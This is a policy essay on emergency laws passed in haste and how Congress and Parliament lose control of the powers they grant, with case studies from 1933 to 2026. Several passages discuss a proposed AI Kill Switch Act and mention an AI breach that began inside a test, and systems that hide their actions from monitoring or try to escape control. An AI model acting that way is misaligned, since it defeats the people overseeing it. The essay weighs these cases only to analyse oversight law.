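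*Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009) reports that frightened Americans increased the cash they held by $1.78 billion, or more than 30 percent, between 8 February and 8 March 1933. Every state closed its banks or restricted withdrawals. President Roosevelt took office on 4 March and closed all the country's banks from Monday 6 March, relying on section 5(b) of a wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. He called Congress into session for noon on Thursday 9 March, twelve hours before his order was due to expire.

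The new House was meeting for the first time that day and had not yet set up its banking committee. Joseph Byrns, the Democratic leader, asked for unanimous consent to debate the administration's bill for 40 minutes without amendments. Bertrand Snell, the Republican leader, objected that the bill was "not even in print" but agreed because "the house is burning down" (Congressional Record, 1933). Robert Luce, a Republican who knew banking law well, said nobody could grasp the bill from one reading. About four hours earlier, he had introduced his own bill on preferred shares in banks, unaware that the administration's bill covered the same subject. The House passed the administration's bill without a recorded vote.

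Senators had little more information. Duncan Fletcher, who chaired the banking committee, wanted it to approve the bill within an hour if it could. The only copies were from a small confidential printing for the committee. Huey Long of Louisiana said he had been trying "all night and all day" to find out what was in the bill, and first saw it when the clerk began reading. During the debate, he wrote an amendment to let the president bring state banks into the Federal Reserve System, because he feared that most would otherwise fail. The Senate rejected it and passed the bill 73–7. Roosevelt signed the bill that night, hardly more than an hour after Congress finished, according to *President's Dictation*, a newspaper report from the time.

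Section 1 approved everything the president and the treasury secretary had done under section 5(b) since 4 March, which settled doubts about whether the closure was legal. It also approved in advance whatever they did under that section "hereafter".

Section 2 rewrote section 5(b). The 1917 version applied in wartime and exempted transfers of credit wholly within the United States. The new version also applied "during any other period of national emergency declared by the President" and dropped the exemption. The bill contained the full new version but didn't mark the changes, so a reader had to compare it with the 1917 law to find them.

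Henry Steagall, who managed the bill in the House, did explain that the powers would no longer depend on a war. Louis McFadden, the Republican who led debate for the other side, called the bill "a dictatorship over finance" but described the changes to the 1917 powers as "slight". The powers had no expiry date, and later presidents used them for purposes far removed from banking. Senator Thomas Gore of Oklahoma had telegraphed a constituent that day to say that the whole law should expire at the end of the session, so that Congress would have a reason to write a better one.

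### Whether the law had to pass that day

Banks began to reopen on Monday 13 March, and depositors queued to put their money back. Silber calculates that they had returned more than half of the hoarded cash within two weeks and two-thirds by the end of the month. The Dow Jones index rose 15.34 percent on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure.

Silber credits the law's currency provisions, which let the Federal Reserve issue money against a much wider range of bank assets. Together with a promise to supply the reopened banks with as much currency as they needed, these provisions amounted to a full guarantee of deposits. Economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore instead credited Roosevelt's later policy of devaluing the dollar and described markets as quiet during his first month. Silber replies that they ignored the jump on 15 March. The return of cash to the banks also fits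 his timing better than theirs. But the closure, the law and Roosevelt's first radio address all came within eight days, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

It is also unclear whether the law had to pass in an afternoon. Byrns had told members that it would let the president reopen banks the next day, but Roosevelt extended the closure, and none reopened until Monday. Congress could have approved the closure on Thursday and spent the weekend on the rest, though the Treasury might then have had trouble getting new currency to the banks in time. Senator Tom Connally of Texas voted for the law but said he would rather keep the banks shut for another week and legislate carefully.

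The speed of the vote may itself have helped. Treasury Secretary William Woodin said its "extraordinary rapidity" encouraged the country, according to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. Woodin was not a neutral judge, but a panic depends partly on whether people believe the government can act.

The text was also less improvised than it looked to the members hearing it. Awalt, who supervised national banks as acting comptroller of the currency, explains in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* that the parts on managing weak banks and issuing preferred shares were older than the March emergency and that Roosevelt's Democrats had not drafted them. Specialists inside the government had therefore had time to think about much of the bill, but members of Congress had no time to question the specialists. When Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked how officials would decide which banks were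 sound enough to open, Fletcher said he did not know what course they would take.

### The overnight replacement of the PATRIOT Act

On 19 September 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft outlined his anti-terrorism proposals, many of which were not new. History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), an opinion piece by a law professor, reports that observers at the time saw the bill as a collection of ideas that legislators had repeatedly rejected before the attacks.

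| Date (2001) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October | The House Judiciary Committee approves its bill 36–0 |
| 4 October | Senate leaders introduce a separate bill |
| 9 October | Russ Feingold refuses to let the Senate pass it without debate |
| 11 October | The Senate passes its bill 96–1 |
| 12 October | House leaders replace the committee's bill, and the House passes the new text 337–79 |
| 24 October | The House passes the final version 357–66 |
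| 25 October | The Senate passes the final version 98–1 |
| 26 October | President Bush signs it |

The House Judiciary Committee was known for partisan quarrels, but its Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner, and its senior Democrat, John Conyers, negotiated a compromise. Members debated it for more than six hours before approving it (House Judiciary Committee 2001).

In the Senate, Majority Leader Tom Daschle asked for unanimous consent to pass, without debate or amendments, a bill that McCullagh (2001) put at 243 pages. Feingold, a fellow Democrat, refused. "I can't quite understand why we can't have just a few hours of debate," he said (Holland, 2001, *Senator Blocks Attempt to Pass Bill*). Two days later he got four hours of debate, shared between supporters and opponents, and time to offer four amendments.

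According to McCullagh, the Senate voted 83–13 to set aside a Feingold amendment that would have narrowed the government's power to monitor people who use a computer without permission. It voted 90–7 to set aside another on roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Senators also rejected his limits on demands for business records. That power became section 215 of the law, and the government later used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

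That night, House Republican leaders and administration officials agreed on a new text close to the Senate's. Louise Slaughter, a Democrat on the House Rules Committee, said in the Congressional Record that the committee's members heard about the new bill at 7 a.m. on 12 October. John Linder, the Republican asking the House to take it up that day, could describe some of the changes but said, "I have not read them." Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, said his copy was "still warm" from the photocopier.

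The House considered the bill under a special rule (*Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975, PATRIOT Act of 2001*, Congressional Record, 2001). The rule treated the new text as already adopted, so members never voted on whether to replace the committee's version. It allowed one hour of debate and no amendments. David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, complained that without a summary of each section, members would be voting "blind". Obey said the bill was 140 pages long, while others said it was 187.

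Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat who supported the bill, answered that the text had been available since 8 a.m. and its main ideas for weeks. The House Judiciary Committee's *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001), written by majority staff, describes most of the core provisions as "very similar or identical" to those in the committee's bill, which supports his point.

But some of the differences were important. Slaughter noted that the new powers would last five years, instead of two, before Congress had to review them. William Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, found that officials could share evidence from grand juries, which investigate crimes in secret, without a court order. Deutsch himself pointed to a change he liked, a broader offence of harbouring terrorists. The American Civil Liberties Union also found faults within hours, and its *Letter to the House Urging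 Them to Vote "No"* (2001) listed them for members that day. Under the closed rule, members could not fix these faults individually. They could only send the whole bill back to committee or vote against it.

After the 12 October vote, which accounts of the unread bill often focus on, members had another 12 days before the House voted on the final version. Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 394* shows that the House passed it under suspension of the rules, again without amendments. Opposition fell from 79 votes to 66. Anthrax sent through the mail had closed the House's offices for part of that time, which made the extra days less useful. Still, if members had voted yes only because they had not read the bill, more of them should have changed their minds by 24 October.

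### Four days for a British data law

On 8 April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of whom their customers contacted, when and from where. Britain's rules were based on the directive, and ministers feared that companies would start deleting records the police needed.

The government did not announce a replacement until 10 July. It introduced the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill on Monday 14 July, the Commons passed it on Tuesday, and it became law on Thursday. David Davis, a Conservative MP, complained that the two coalition parties had spent three months arguing over the bill and then given the Commons a day to decide.

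The bill had only eight sections, so MPs could have read it quickly. On the day of the Commons debate, a group of internet law academics wrote to warn MPs that the bill did more than restore the old powers. But the leaders of all three main parties supported it, and MPs rejected an attempt to make it expire at the end of 2014 instead of 2016.

Davis and a Labour MP, Tom Watson, took the government to court. In July 2015 the High Court ruled that the law's rules on keeping data were incompatible with EU law because they did not reserve access for cases of serious crime or require a court or independent body to approve it first. The judges took both requirements from the April 2014 ruling, issued three months before the government introduced the bill. They also remarked that laws made in haste are more prone to error. The government appealed, and in December 2016, ten days before the Act was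 due to expire, the EU's court confirmed that member states could not require companies to keep everyone's data indiscriminately.

### Who reads bills for members

Members of Congress seldom read long bills in full, even when they have weeks to do so. Much of the text amends other laws, often by replacing a few words in a paragraph that the bill does not reproduce. Members rely on committee colleagues, party leaders, their own staff and outside groups to tell them what a bill would do and who objects to it.

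In *Legislating in the Dark* (2015), political scientist James Curry found that House leaders and committee chairs have far more staff and expertise than other members and use this advantage to win votes. They can withhold a bill's text until shortly before the vote, change it at the last minute, or write it in language that only specialists understand. Members who cannot check the bill themselves tend to accept their leaders' description of it. House leaders used the first two methods on 12 October 2001.

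Leaders may also publish late because they have only just reached a deal. But a late deal can leave members without advice from the colleagues they would normally ask. In 1933 Luce told fellow Republicans that he could not advise them on the banking bill. In 2001 the committee's 36–0 vote had shown other House members that both civil libertarians and law-and-order conservatives could accept its text, but they had no such assurance about the bill that replaced it. DeFazio asked a committee member who had voted for the original what was in the new bill, and he replied that nobody could know. Giving those 36 members a day with the new text might have helped the House more than giving all 435 members an hour.

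A House rule gives members 72 hours to read a bill before voting on it, but a majority can waive this requirement, and suspension of the rules also sets it aside. Before 2019, the rule required three calendar days, so leaders could publish a bill late on Monday night and hold the vote on Wednesday morning. One afternoon in December 2020, leaders published a 5,593-page bill on government spending and pandemic relief, and both chambers passed it that night.

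The 72-hour rule probably discourages some unnecessary haste even though it can be waived, because leaders who want a waiver still have to find the votes for it and answer complaints. A rule without waivers would be hard to defend in an emergency. Congress passed the 2001 authorization of force about three days after the attacks, and a strict 72-hour wait would have used up nearly all of that time.

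### Unread text and untested text

Members who have not read a bill may approve something they would otherwise have rejected. Leaders can reduce this risk in a few hours by distributing copies, marking every change to existing law, and having staff from both parties write a summary. In 1933, a marked copy would have shown members that the bill removed the requirement of a war from section 5(b).

Members may also know what a bill says without seeing how an official could abuse it or why a court might overturn it. Finding those problems usually takes an opponent with expertise and time. The British data law is the clearest example, because its text was short and public but its faults still became law. Steagall told the House in plain words what section 2 would do, but nobody in that debate asked what would stop a president from keeping an emergency going for years.

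Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, asked for this kind of testing in 2001. He wanted to send the bill to law schools and civil liberties groups over the weekend, then let members offer amendments based on what those groups found. The delay of about four days might not have changed much, since Feingold had explained his objections to the Senate the night before and lost heavily. Many senators evidently understood the powers he wanted to limit and preferred to grant them.

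Members would catch even fewer of the problems in a shutdown power by reading the text. Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act noticed that it might not cover a breach that began inside a test, but they could compare the published bill with an account of the Hugging Face incident. A member who read the testing clause overnight could think it a sensible exemption for safety research. If leaders had only a day, they could still give the draft to a few outside experts for several hours and allow amendments afterwards. An AI developer's lawyers would quickly point out powers that went too far, but they might keep quiet about a loophole that helped their client, so leaders would also need to consult someone who wanted the power to work.

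## What happened to powers granted in haste

Presidents have used the 2001 authorization for military force, the 1933 emergency banking law and the PATRIOT Act for purposes that few members of Congress discussed when they voted. The 2001 authorization is still in effect after 25 years. Congress took 44 years to restrict the emergency powers in the banking law. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk, expired in 2020 because Congress had given it an end date and could not agree on a renewal.

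### From al-Qaeda to the Islamic State

The force authorization does not mention groups that joined the enemy after the September 2001 attacks. Government lawyers extended it to *associated forces*, groups that fight alongside al-Qaeda or the Taliban against the United States. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a group does not qualify if it only shares al-Qaeda's ideology. Outsiders could not check how officials applied this distinction. In 2013 a Pentagon spokesperson said the list should stay classified because publishing it would give the groups more credibility.

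In September 2014 President Obama relied on the 2001 authorization to fight the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Al-Qaeda had publicly disowned the group by then, so the administration cited their former ties rather than a current alliance. In November 2016 it extended the authorization to al-Shabaab, a Somali group formed in 2006 that had pledged loyalty to al-Qaeda and plotted attacks on Americans. *The Risk of Delay* (Reznik, 2017) reports that Bush and Obama cited the authorization 37 times for military or related action, in countries including the Philippines, Georgia and Kenya. The executive branch's *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework* lists six countries where the United States used force in 2019 and gives the 2001 law as the statutory basis.

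An army captain, Nathan Smith, sued in 2016, arguing that Congress had never approved a war against the Islamic State. A federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the authorization covered the war.

Many members of Congress wanted a new law but could not agree on one. Obama's draft of February 2015 would have expired after three years and ruled out "enduring offensive ground combat operations". Republicans found it too restrictive, while many Democrats feared it would lead to a wider war. That December Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed extending the powers Obama already claimed for three years if the president published a list of the groups he was fighting, but this also failed. Because the president could keep fighting under the 2001 law, neither party had to accept a compromise it disliked.

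Congress accepted some of the expansion. It used the phrase "associated forces" itself in a 2011 law on military detention, and it paid for the campaign against the Islamic State. Relying on the old law also spared members a vote on the new war.

### Emergency economic powers after 1933

A 1933 banking law extended section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act to peacetime emergencies. Presidents then used it for much of the country's foreign economic policy, sometimes relying on an emergency that a predecessor had declared for a different reason. The examples below come from *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024).

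| Year | Use of section 5(b) | Emergency behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Truman imposes sanctions on China and North Korea | Truman's own, over Korea |
| 1960 and 1962 | Eisenhower and Kennedy change the rules on hoarding and exporting gold | Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 |
| 1968 | Johnson limits American companies' investment abroad | Truman's, over Korea |
| 1971 | Nixon adds a 10 percent surcharge to imports | Nixon's own, over the balance of payments |
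| 1976 | Ford continues export controls after their statute lapses | Nixon's, over the balance of payments |

Nixon did not mention the Trading with the Enemy Act in his proclamation because the surcharge fell mainly on American allies. When an importer challenged the surcharge, the government's lawyers cited the Act, and an appeals court accepted their argument in 1975.

In 1974 a Senate special committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias reported that the country had been in a state of emergency since March 1933. It found at least 470 significant emergency statutes with no time limit. Mathias said that most Americans had lived their whole lives under emergency government.

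The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the old emergencies but made an exception for section 5(b), because sanctions and monetary policy depended on it. In 1977 Congress limited the section to wartime again and replaced its peacetime powers with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but it let the existing embargoes on Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia continue under the old law as long as presidents kept renewing them.

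### Telephone records under section 215

Before 2001, the FBI could ask a secret surveillance court for the records of only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and vehicle rental companies. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

The National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. In May 2006 the surveillance court approved the programme under section 215, which by then required the records to be "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The government argued that nearly everyone's records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered. The court's judges renewed the programme more than 30 times without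 hearing from anyone opposed to it.

Members of Congress knew little more than the public did. When Congress renewed section 215 in 2011, the House Intelligence Committee did not share the administration's written account of the programme with other members. Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2013, using a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The following January, a federal privacy watchdog reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme changed the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

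On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorized the National Security Agency to collect phone records in bulk. The government had argued that Congress approved its interpretation by renewing the section. The judges replied that Congress could hardly have approved a programme that many of its members did not know about. They left the next step to Congress, and the USA FREEDOM Act, signed on 2 June, required the agency to stop bulk collection within six months.

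### Taking a power back

Expansion followed much the same steps in all three cases.

| Step | Force authorization | Section 5(b) | Section 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is vague | It names no enemy | It covers any emergency the president declares | It covers "any tangible things" |
| Officials read it broadly | It includes associated forces | A payments deficit is an emergency | Everyone's phone records are relevant |
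| Nobody corrects them early | The list is secret and a judge dismisses a lawsuit | An appeals court upholds the surcharge | A secret court approves |
| Agencies come to rely on it | Operations in six countries in 2019 | Sanctions, gold rules and export controls | A national database of calls |
| Repeal is difficult | Parties disagree on a replacement | Embargoes need another legal basis | The section expires without a repeal |

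The president's veto can make a power harder to take back than to grant. Congress can grant a power by simple majority, and the president will usually be glad to sign. To take it back over a veto, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators can protect the power even if every representative wants to end it. Justice Neil Gorsuch called this the "retrieval problem" in November 2025, when the Supreme Court heard a case about President Trump's tariffs. In his later opinion, excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he accepted that Congress could use its control of government money to bargain with a president, but thought a lost power might still prove "almost impossible" to retrieve.

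An article on the legal site Lawfare disputes this, arguing that Congress has various ways to resist even when a president threatens a veto. The record partly supports this, because Ford, Carter and Obama all signed laws that restricted emergency powers. But Ford and Carter did so after Vietnam and Watergate, and Obama did so after Snowden's leak and a defeat in court. Congress may have to wait a long time before another scandal that large makes such a law possible.

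*Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, compares the ways Congress can protect itself when it grants a power. Automatic expiry works well because a president who wants to keep the power has to persuade Congress to renew it. The essay's example is a 1974 trade law that lets presidents impose a temporary import surcharge for no more than 150 days. Withholding money works only if the power is expensive to use. A shutdown power would cost the government very little, so Congress could do little to restrain it by cutting a budget.

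### What expiry dates changed

The PATRIOT Act set an expiry date of 31 December 2005 for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, so the sunset clause led to only one review of most of these powers. Section 215 was one of the two that kept an expiry date.

| Deadline for section 215 | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| End of 2005 | Two short extensions, then a renewal with new conditions |
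| End of 2009 | Extensions of two months and then a year, with no changes |
| February 2011 | Extensions of three months and then four years, with no changes |
| 1 June 2015 | A lapse of about a day, then a ban on bulk collection |
| December 2019 | A three-month extension |
| 15 March 2020 | Expiry |

The renewals of 2010 and 2011 were routine largely because few people knew what they were renewing. By 2015 members knew, a court had just ruled against the government, and enough senators were willing to let the deadline pass that Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, could not find the votes to extend the section unchanged.

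The section expired for good five years later. *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), by the law firm Wiley, called this a surprise because Congress usually kept such powers going while it debated reforms. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the two chambers never agreed on a final text, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Under an exception in the sunset clause, officials could still use the power in investigations that began before the deadline. The Department of Justice later told Congress that the FBI had not used the power in newer investigations but had relied on the exception in a limited number of older ones.

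Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974. It let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people, including British citizens, from living in Great Britain. These powers would end after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament kept renewing them and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. A permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000, replaced them after more than 26 years.

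MPs could accept or reject a renewal order but not amend it, and few wanted to be responsible for leaving the police without powers if another bomb went off. Larger changes came with the new Acts, whose text MPs could debate. The 1984 Act, which followed an independent review, put a three-year limit on each ban but also extended the police powers to international terrorism. Another review in 1987 recommended ending the bans, but ministers kept them until 1998, when a new government let that part of the law lapse.

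In 2026 the expiry date of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gave Congress more influence than some members wanted. The section lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their conversations with Americans. In April Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, and Congress settled for an extension to 30 April, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reports. Congress then added 45 days, according to The Washington Times (2026). In June members of both parties helped defeat another temporary extension, according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the section lapsed on 12 June.

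The negotiations had been about privacy until Trump chose Bill Pulte as temporary head of national intelligence. Democrats did not trust Pulte and refused to separate his appointment from the negotiations. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that experts expected collection to continue until March 2027 despite the lapse, because the surveillance court had already certified the programme until then. Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that companies might challenge the continued collection in court.

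### Whether haste was the cause

Haste is probably not the main reason Congress loses control of emergency powers, because it has also struggled to control IEEPA, which it wrote slowly. A House subcommittee spent more than a year on the reform and compiled a legislative history of nearly 700 pages. The committee wrote in its report that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief". Yet by 1 September 2025 presidents had declared 77 emergencies under the Act, and 46 were still in effect, according to Casey and colleagues. The oldest dates from 1979, when Iran took American embassy staff hostage.

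In 2025 Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under IEEPA, which does not mention them, citing its power to "regulate" imports. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 20 February 2026, just over a year after he had announced the first tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that six justices read "regulate" as not including a power to tax. Three dissented, partly because the 1975 ruling on Nixon's import surcharge had read the same words as allowing it. Lower courts had also ruled against Trump but let him keep collecting the tariffs during the appeals.

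IEEPA is an imperfect example of careful drafting, because Congress reused old language in it. The words about regulating imports had been added to section 5(b) in December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor. Congress also relied on a safeguard in the 1976 law, which let it end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Still, Congress deliberately let presidents decide what counts as an emergency and renew it every year, and these choices have done the most to keep emergencies going.

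The history of section 215 is also evidence against blaming haste. The government based its case for bulk collection on the word "relevant", which Congress added in March 2006 as a restriction, after months of debate. The hurried law of 2001 did not contain the word. The surveillance court accepted the government's interpretation in May 2006.

Some hurried powers have ended on schedule. The Treasury's power to buy assets under the 2008 bank rescue expired in 2010. Britain's Coronavirus Act passed within a week in March 2020, and most of its temporary powers ended two years later. The second American coronavirus law, also passed in March 2020, made many employers provide paid sick leave until the end of that year, when Congress let the requirement lapse. But Britain's hurried data law of 2014 ended on time in 2016 only because Parliament had replaced it with a longer, permanent one.

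People tend to study the powers that caused trouble, so a list of famous cases will make it look normal for emergency powers to expand. Between 1916 and the end of 1917, Congress passed 22 laws that let the president take control of private property. It ended many wartime powers in 1921, and hardly anyone writes about those. It kept the Trading with the Enemy Act because the government still held a large amount of seized property, which left section 5(b) of that law available to later presidents.

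A fair test would take every emergency law over several decades, record how quickly each passed, and count how many expanded. Vrablic's *On Target* tries something similar with only three American defence laws, examining whether they kept to their original purpose. It finds that relations within Congress and between Congress and the White House were the most useful predictor, and the closeness of an election the least useful. Three laws are too few to settle the question. Vrablic's expectation that bipartisan laws stay closer to their purpose is also hard to reconcile with the force authorization, which only one member opposed.

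Haste probably matters most when a law is first written. Members with three days to write it may not know whom they are fighting, so they write broadly, and they have little time to look for loopholes. But Congress had 13 years to revise the force authorization before Obama used it against the Islamic State. The speed of the original vote cannot explain why Congress left the text unchanged for so long.

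### Wording that predicts expansion

The table compares three features of six laws. The ratings are judgements, and the laws are not a random sample.

| Law | Time to pass | Can officials decide when it applies? | Are its targets open-ended? | Does it expire automatically? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force authorization | 3 days | Yes | Yes | No | In force after 25 years |
| Section 5(b), as amended in 1933 | 1 day | Yes | Yes | No | Broad peacetime use until 1977 |
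| IEEPA | Over a year | Yes | Yes | No | 46 emergencies in effect in 2025 |
| Section 215 | 45 days | With a secret court's approval | Yes | Yes | Bulk collection, then expiry |
| Bank rescue | 15 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loans to carmakers, then expiry |
| Paid sick leave, 2020 | About a week | No | No | Yes | Ended on time |

Powers with open-ended targets tend to be used in unexpected ways whether or not the law has an end date, as the loans to carmakers show. End dates mainly affect how long a power lasts. A shutdown power would therefore need both a tightly defined target and an end date.

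The AI Kill Switch Act is worded tightly in some places and loosely in others. A court or a journalist could check whether an incident had reached the act's threshold for deaths or damage. But the trigger for systems that conceal their actions from monitoring could cover a serious attempt to escape control or a trivial fault in a log, and the secretary of homeland security might hold most of the evidence. Congress could require the secretary to publish each order and the legal reasoning behind it, with technical details in a secret annex if necessary. The phone records programme might not have lasted nine years under section 215 if the law had required the government to publish its definition of "relevant".

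Officials might also use the power as a threat. A secretary who can switch off a company's main product could ask for other things, such as early access to a model or a lower price on a government contract, and the company might agree without receiving an order. Publishing orders would not reveal this, so Congress would need to ask both companies and officials how the power was affecting companies.

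Another Lawfare article lists existing export controls among the powers most exposed to Gorsuch's argument. Congress faced no emergency deadline when it wrote the 2018 export control law, and eight years later the Commerce Department used that law to take Fable 5 offline. If Congress passed a narrow shutdown power but left the export law as it was, a secretary who disliked the new conditions could still use the old law. To prevent this, Congress would have to specify that the new law is the only way to order a model offline.

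A tight definition could miss a dangerous system that nobody foresaw, and an end date could fall at a bad time. If the power expired during a quarrel over an unrelated appointment, a developer under a shutdown order might be free to restart its model the next morning. Congress could reduce that risk by letting orders already in force run for another 30 days and by setting the expiry date well away from an election.

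## Fast-track votes in Congress on emergency actions already taken

A power with an expiry date ends unless Congress acts, but the president can renew a national emergency every year until Congress passes a law to end it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 created special procedures to make it easier to get votes on a president's actions. These procedures produce votes, but the votes rarely change anything. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end a national emergency and only one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

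### How a resolution reaches a vote

Under ordinary procedure, a House committee chair can kill a resolution by ignoring it, and 41 senators can keep it from a final vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or "Fast-Track" Legislative Procedures* lists the usual ways around these obstacles:

- The committee has a fixed number of days to send the resolution back to the full chamber.
- If it misses the deadline, the chamber takes the resolution away from it. This is called *discharge*, and it happens automatically or after a motion that leaders cannot refuse.
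- The resolution is *privileged*, meaning that its supporters can bring it to the floor without the leaders' permission.
- A time limit on debate makes cloture unnecessary, so a simple majority of senators is enough.
- Members cannot offer amendments.
- When one chamber passes the resolution, the other has to act on it promptly.

The two laws from the 1970s have most of these features, but neither forbids amendments. The table compares their procedures for stopping a president. A *concurrent resolution* passes both chambers but does not go to the president.

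| | Ending a national emergency | Withdrawing forces by joint resolution | Withdrawing forces by concurrent resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in committee | 15 calendar days | 10 days in the Senate, not counting longer recesses | 15 calendar days |
| If the committee does nothing | Automatic discharge in the Senate, a privileged motion in the House | A senator can move to discharge it, with an hour's debate | Automatic discharge in the Senate, a privileged motion in the House |
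| Floor vote | Within 3 calendar days | After up to 10 hours of debate | Within 3 calendar days |
| Second chamber | Another 15 days and 3 days | No deadline in the House | Another 15 days and 3 days |
| Can the president veto it? | Yes | Yes | No, but it has had no legal force since 1983 |

If a representative introduced a resolution on 1 March to end an emergency, the committee would have until 16 March and the House would have to vote by 19 March. The Senate committee would then have until 3 April, and the Senate would have to vote by 6 April, 36 days after the resolution was introduced. If the Senate changes the text, the Act gives negotiators six days to settle the differences and both chambers six more to vote on the result. It sets no deadline if the chambers send amendments back and forth instead, so a resolution could be delayed indefinitely.

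A resolution can also lose its fast-track status if it is amended. In 2019 the House added a passage on combating anti-Semitism to a resolution to withdraw American forces from Yemen. The Senate parliamentarian reportedly found the passage too unrelated for the resolution to keep that status, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025). The Senate had to pass its own resolution, which the House accepted and President Trump vetoed.

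The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized fighting takes effect even if Congress does nothing, though the president can extend it by up to 30 days by certifying that military necessity requires it. A bill to authorize the fighting gets its own fast track if a member introduces it in the first 30 days. The first chamber's committee must finish by day 36 and the second chamber's by day 46, and both chambers must agree on a text by day 60. Congress has never fully used this timetable and has usually acted faster by other means.

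### What *Chadha* changed

Congress originally planned to end emergencies by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and cannot be vetoed. The Supreme Court ruled out this method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, and the House had voted to overrule them. The Court held that, under the Constitution, Congress can change a person's legal rights only if both chambers pass the same text and the president has the chance to veto it.

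Congress then amended dozens of similar procedures. In 1985 it changed the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency. Senator Charles Mathias, who had helped design the original Act, said that a president who disagreed with both chambers would leave Congress at "the same point of impasse" with either kind of resolution. That was true only because the Supreme Court had already made concurrent resolutions unenforceable. The change was very large compared with the 1976 Act, which had let the two chambers end an emergency without the president's signature.

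Suppose 55 senators and 230 representatives oppose an emergency declaration, the president supports it, and every member votes. The table shows the outcome under the original Act, the present law, and a rule that ends an emergency unless Congress approves it.

| | Act of 1976 | Law since 1985 | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Congress votes on | Ending the emergency | Ending the emergency | Continuing the emergency |
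| Votes needed | Simple majorities | Two-thirds of each chamber after a veto | Simple majorities |
| Result | It ends | It continues | It ends |
| Smallest group in Congress that can keep it going | 50 senators or 218 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 218 representatives and 50 senators, plus the vice president's vote |

Under the present law, the opponents would pass their resolution, the president would veto it, and they would be 12 senators and 60 representatives short of overriding him. Under an approval rule, the president would need majorities in both chambers, and he would have only 45 senators and 205 representatives. An approval rule also needs a fast track, because otherwise 41 senators could block the vote and end an emergency that most of Congress wanted to continue.

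These numbers are close to the real ones for January 2027, when Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If they all opposed an emergency Trump had declared, they could pass a resolution without any Republican votes. To override his veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

### The border wall

Trump declared an emergency on 15 February 2019 to get money for a wall on the Mexican border. Congress voted twice that year to end it.

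| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 22 February | 10 September |
| House vote | 245–182 on 26 February | 236–174 on 27 September |
| Senate vote | 59–41 on 14 March | 54–41 on 25 September |
| Veto | 15 March | 15 October |
| Attempt to override | House, 248–181 on 26 March | Senate, 53–36 on 17 October |
| Votes short of two-thirds | 38 | 7 |

Both chambers had passed the first resolution 27 days after the declaration, even though Trump's party controlled the Senate, so delay in Congress does not explain why the emergency stayed in effect. In the second attempt, the override vote looks closer than it was because 11 senators did not vote.

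A president may agree to end an emergency without being forced to. In 2023 the House voted 229–197 to end the COVID-19 emergency, and the Senate agreed by 68–23. President Biden could have vetoed the resolution and expected the House to sustain the veto. Instead he signed it, although he had opposed it at first, according to one of its sponsors in the Congressional Record. By then the emergency was three years old, and Biden gave up much less by ending it than Trump would have by ending the border emergency.

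### Days that did not count

On 1 February 2025 Trump used emergency powers to announce tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced resolutions on 6 March to end the emergencies behind the Canadian and Mexican tariffs. According to Wake Up To Politics' *House quietly ducks Trump tariff*, that set an 18-day deadline, so the House would have had to vote by 24 March.

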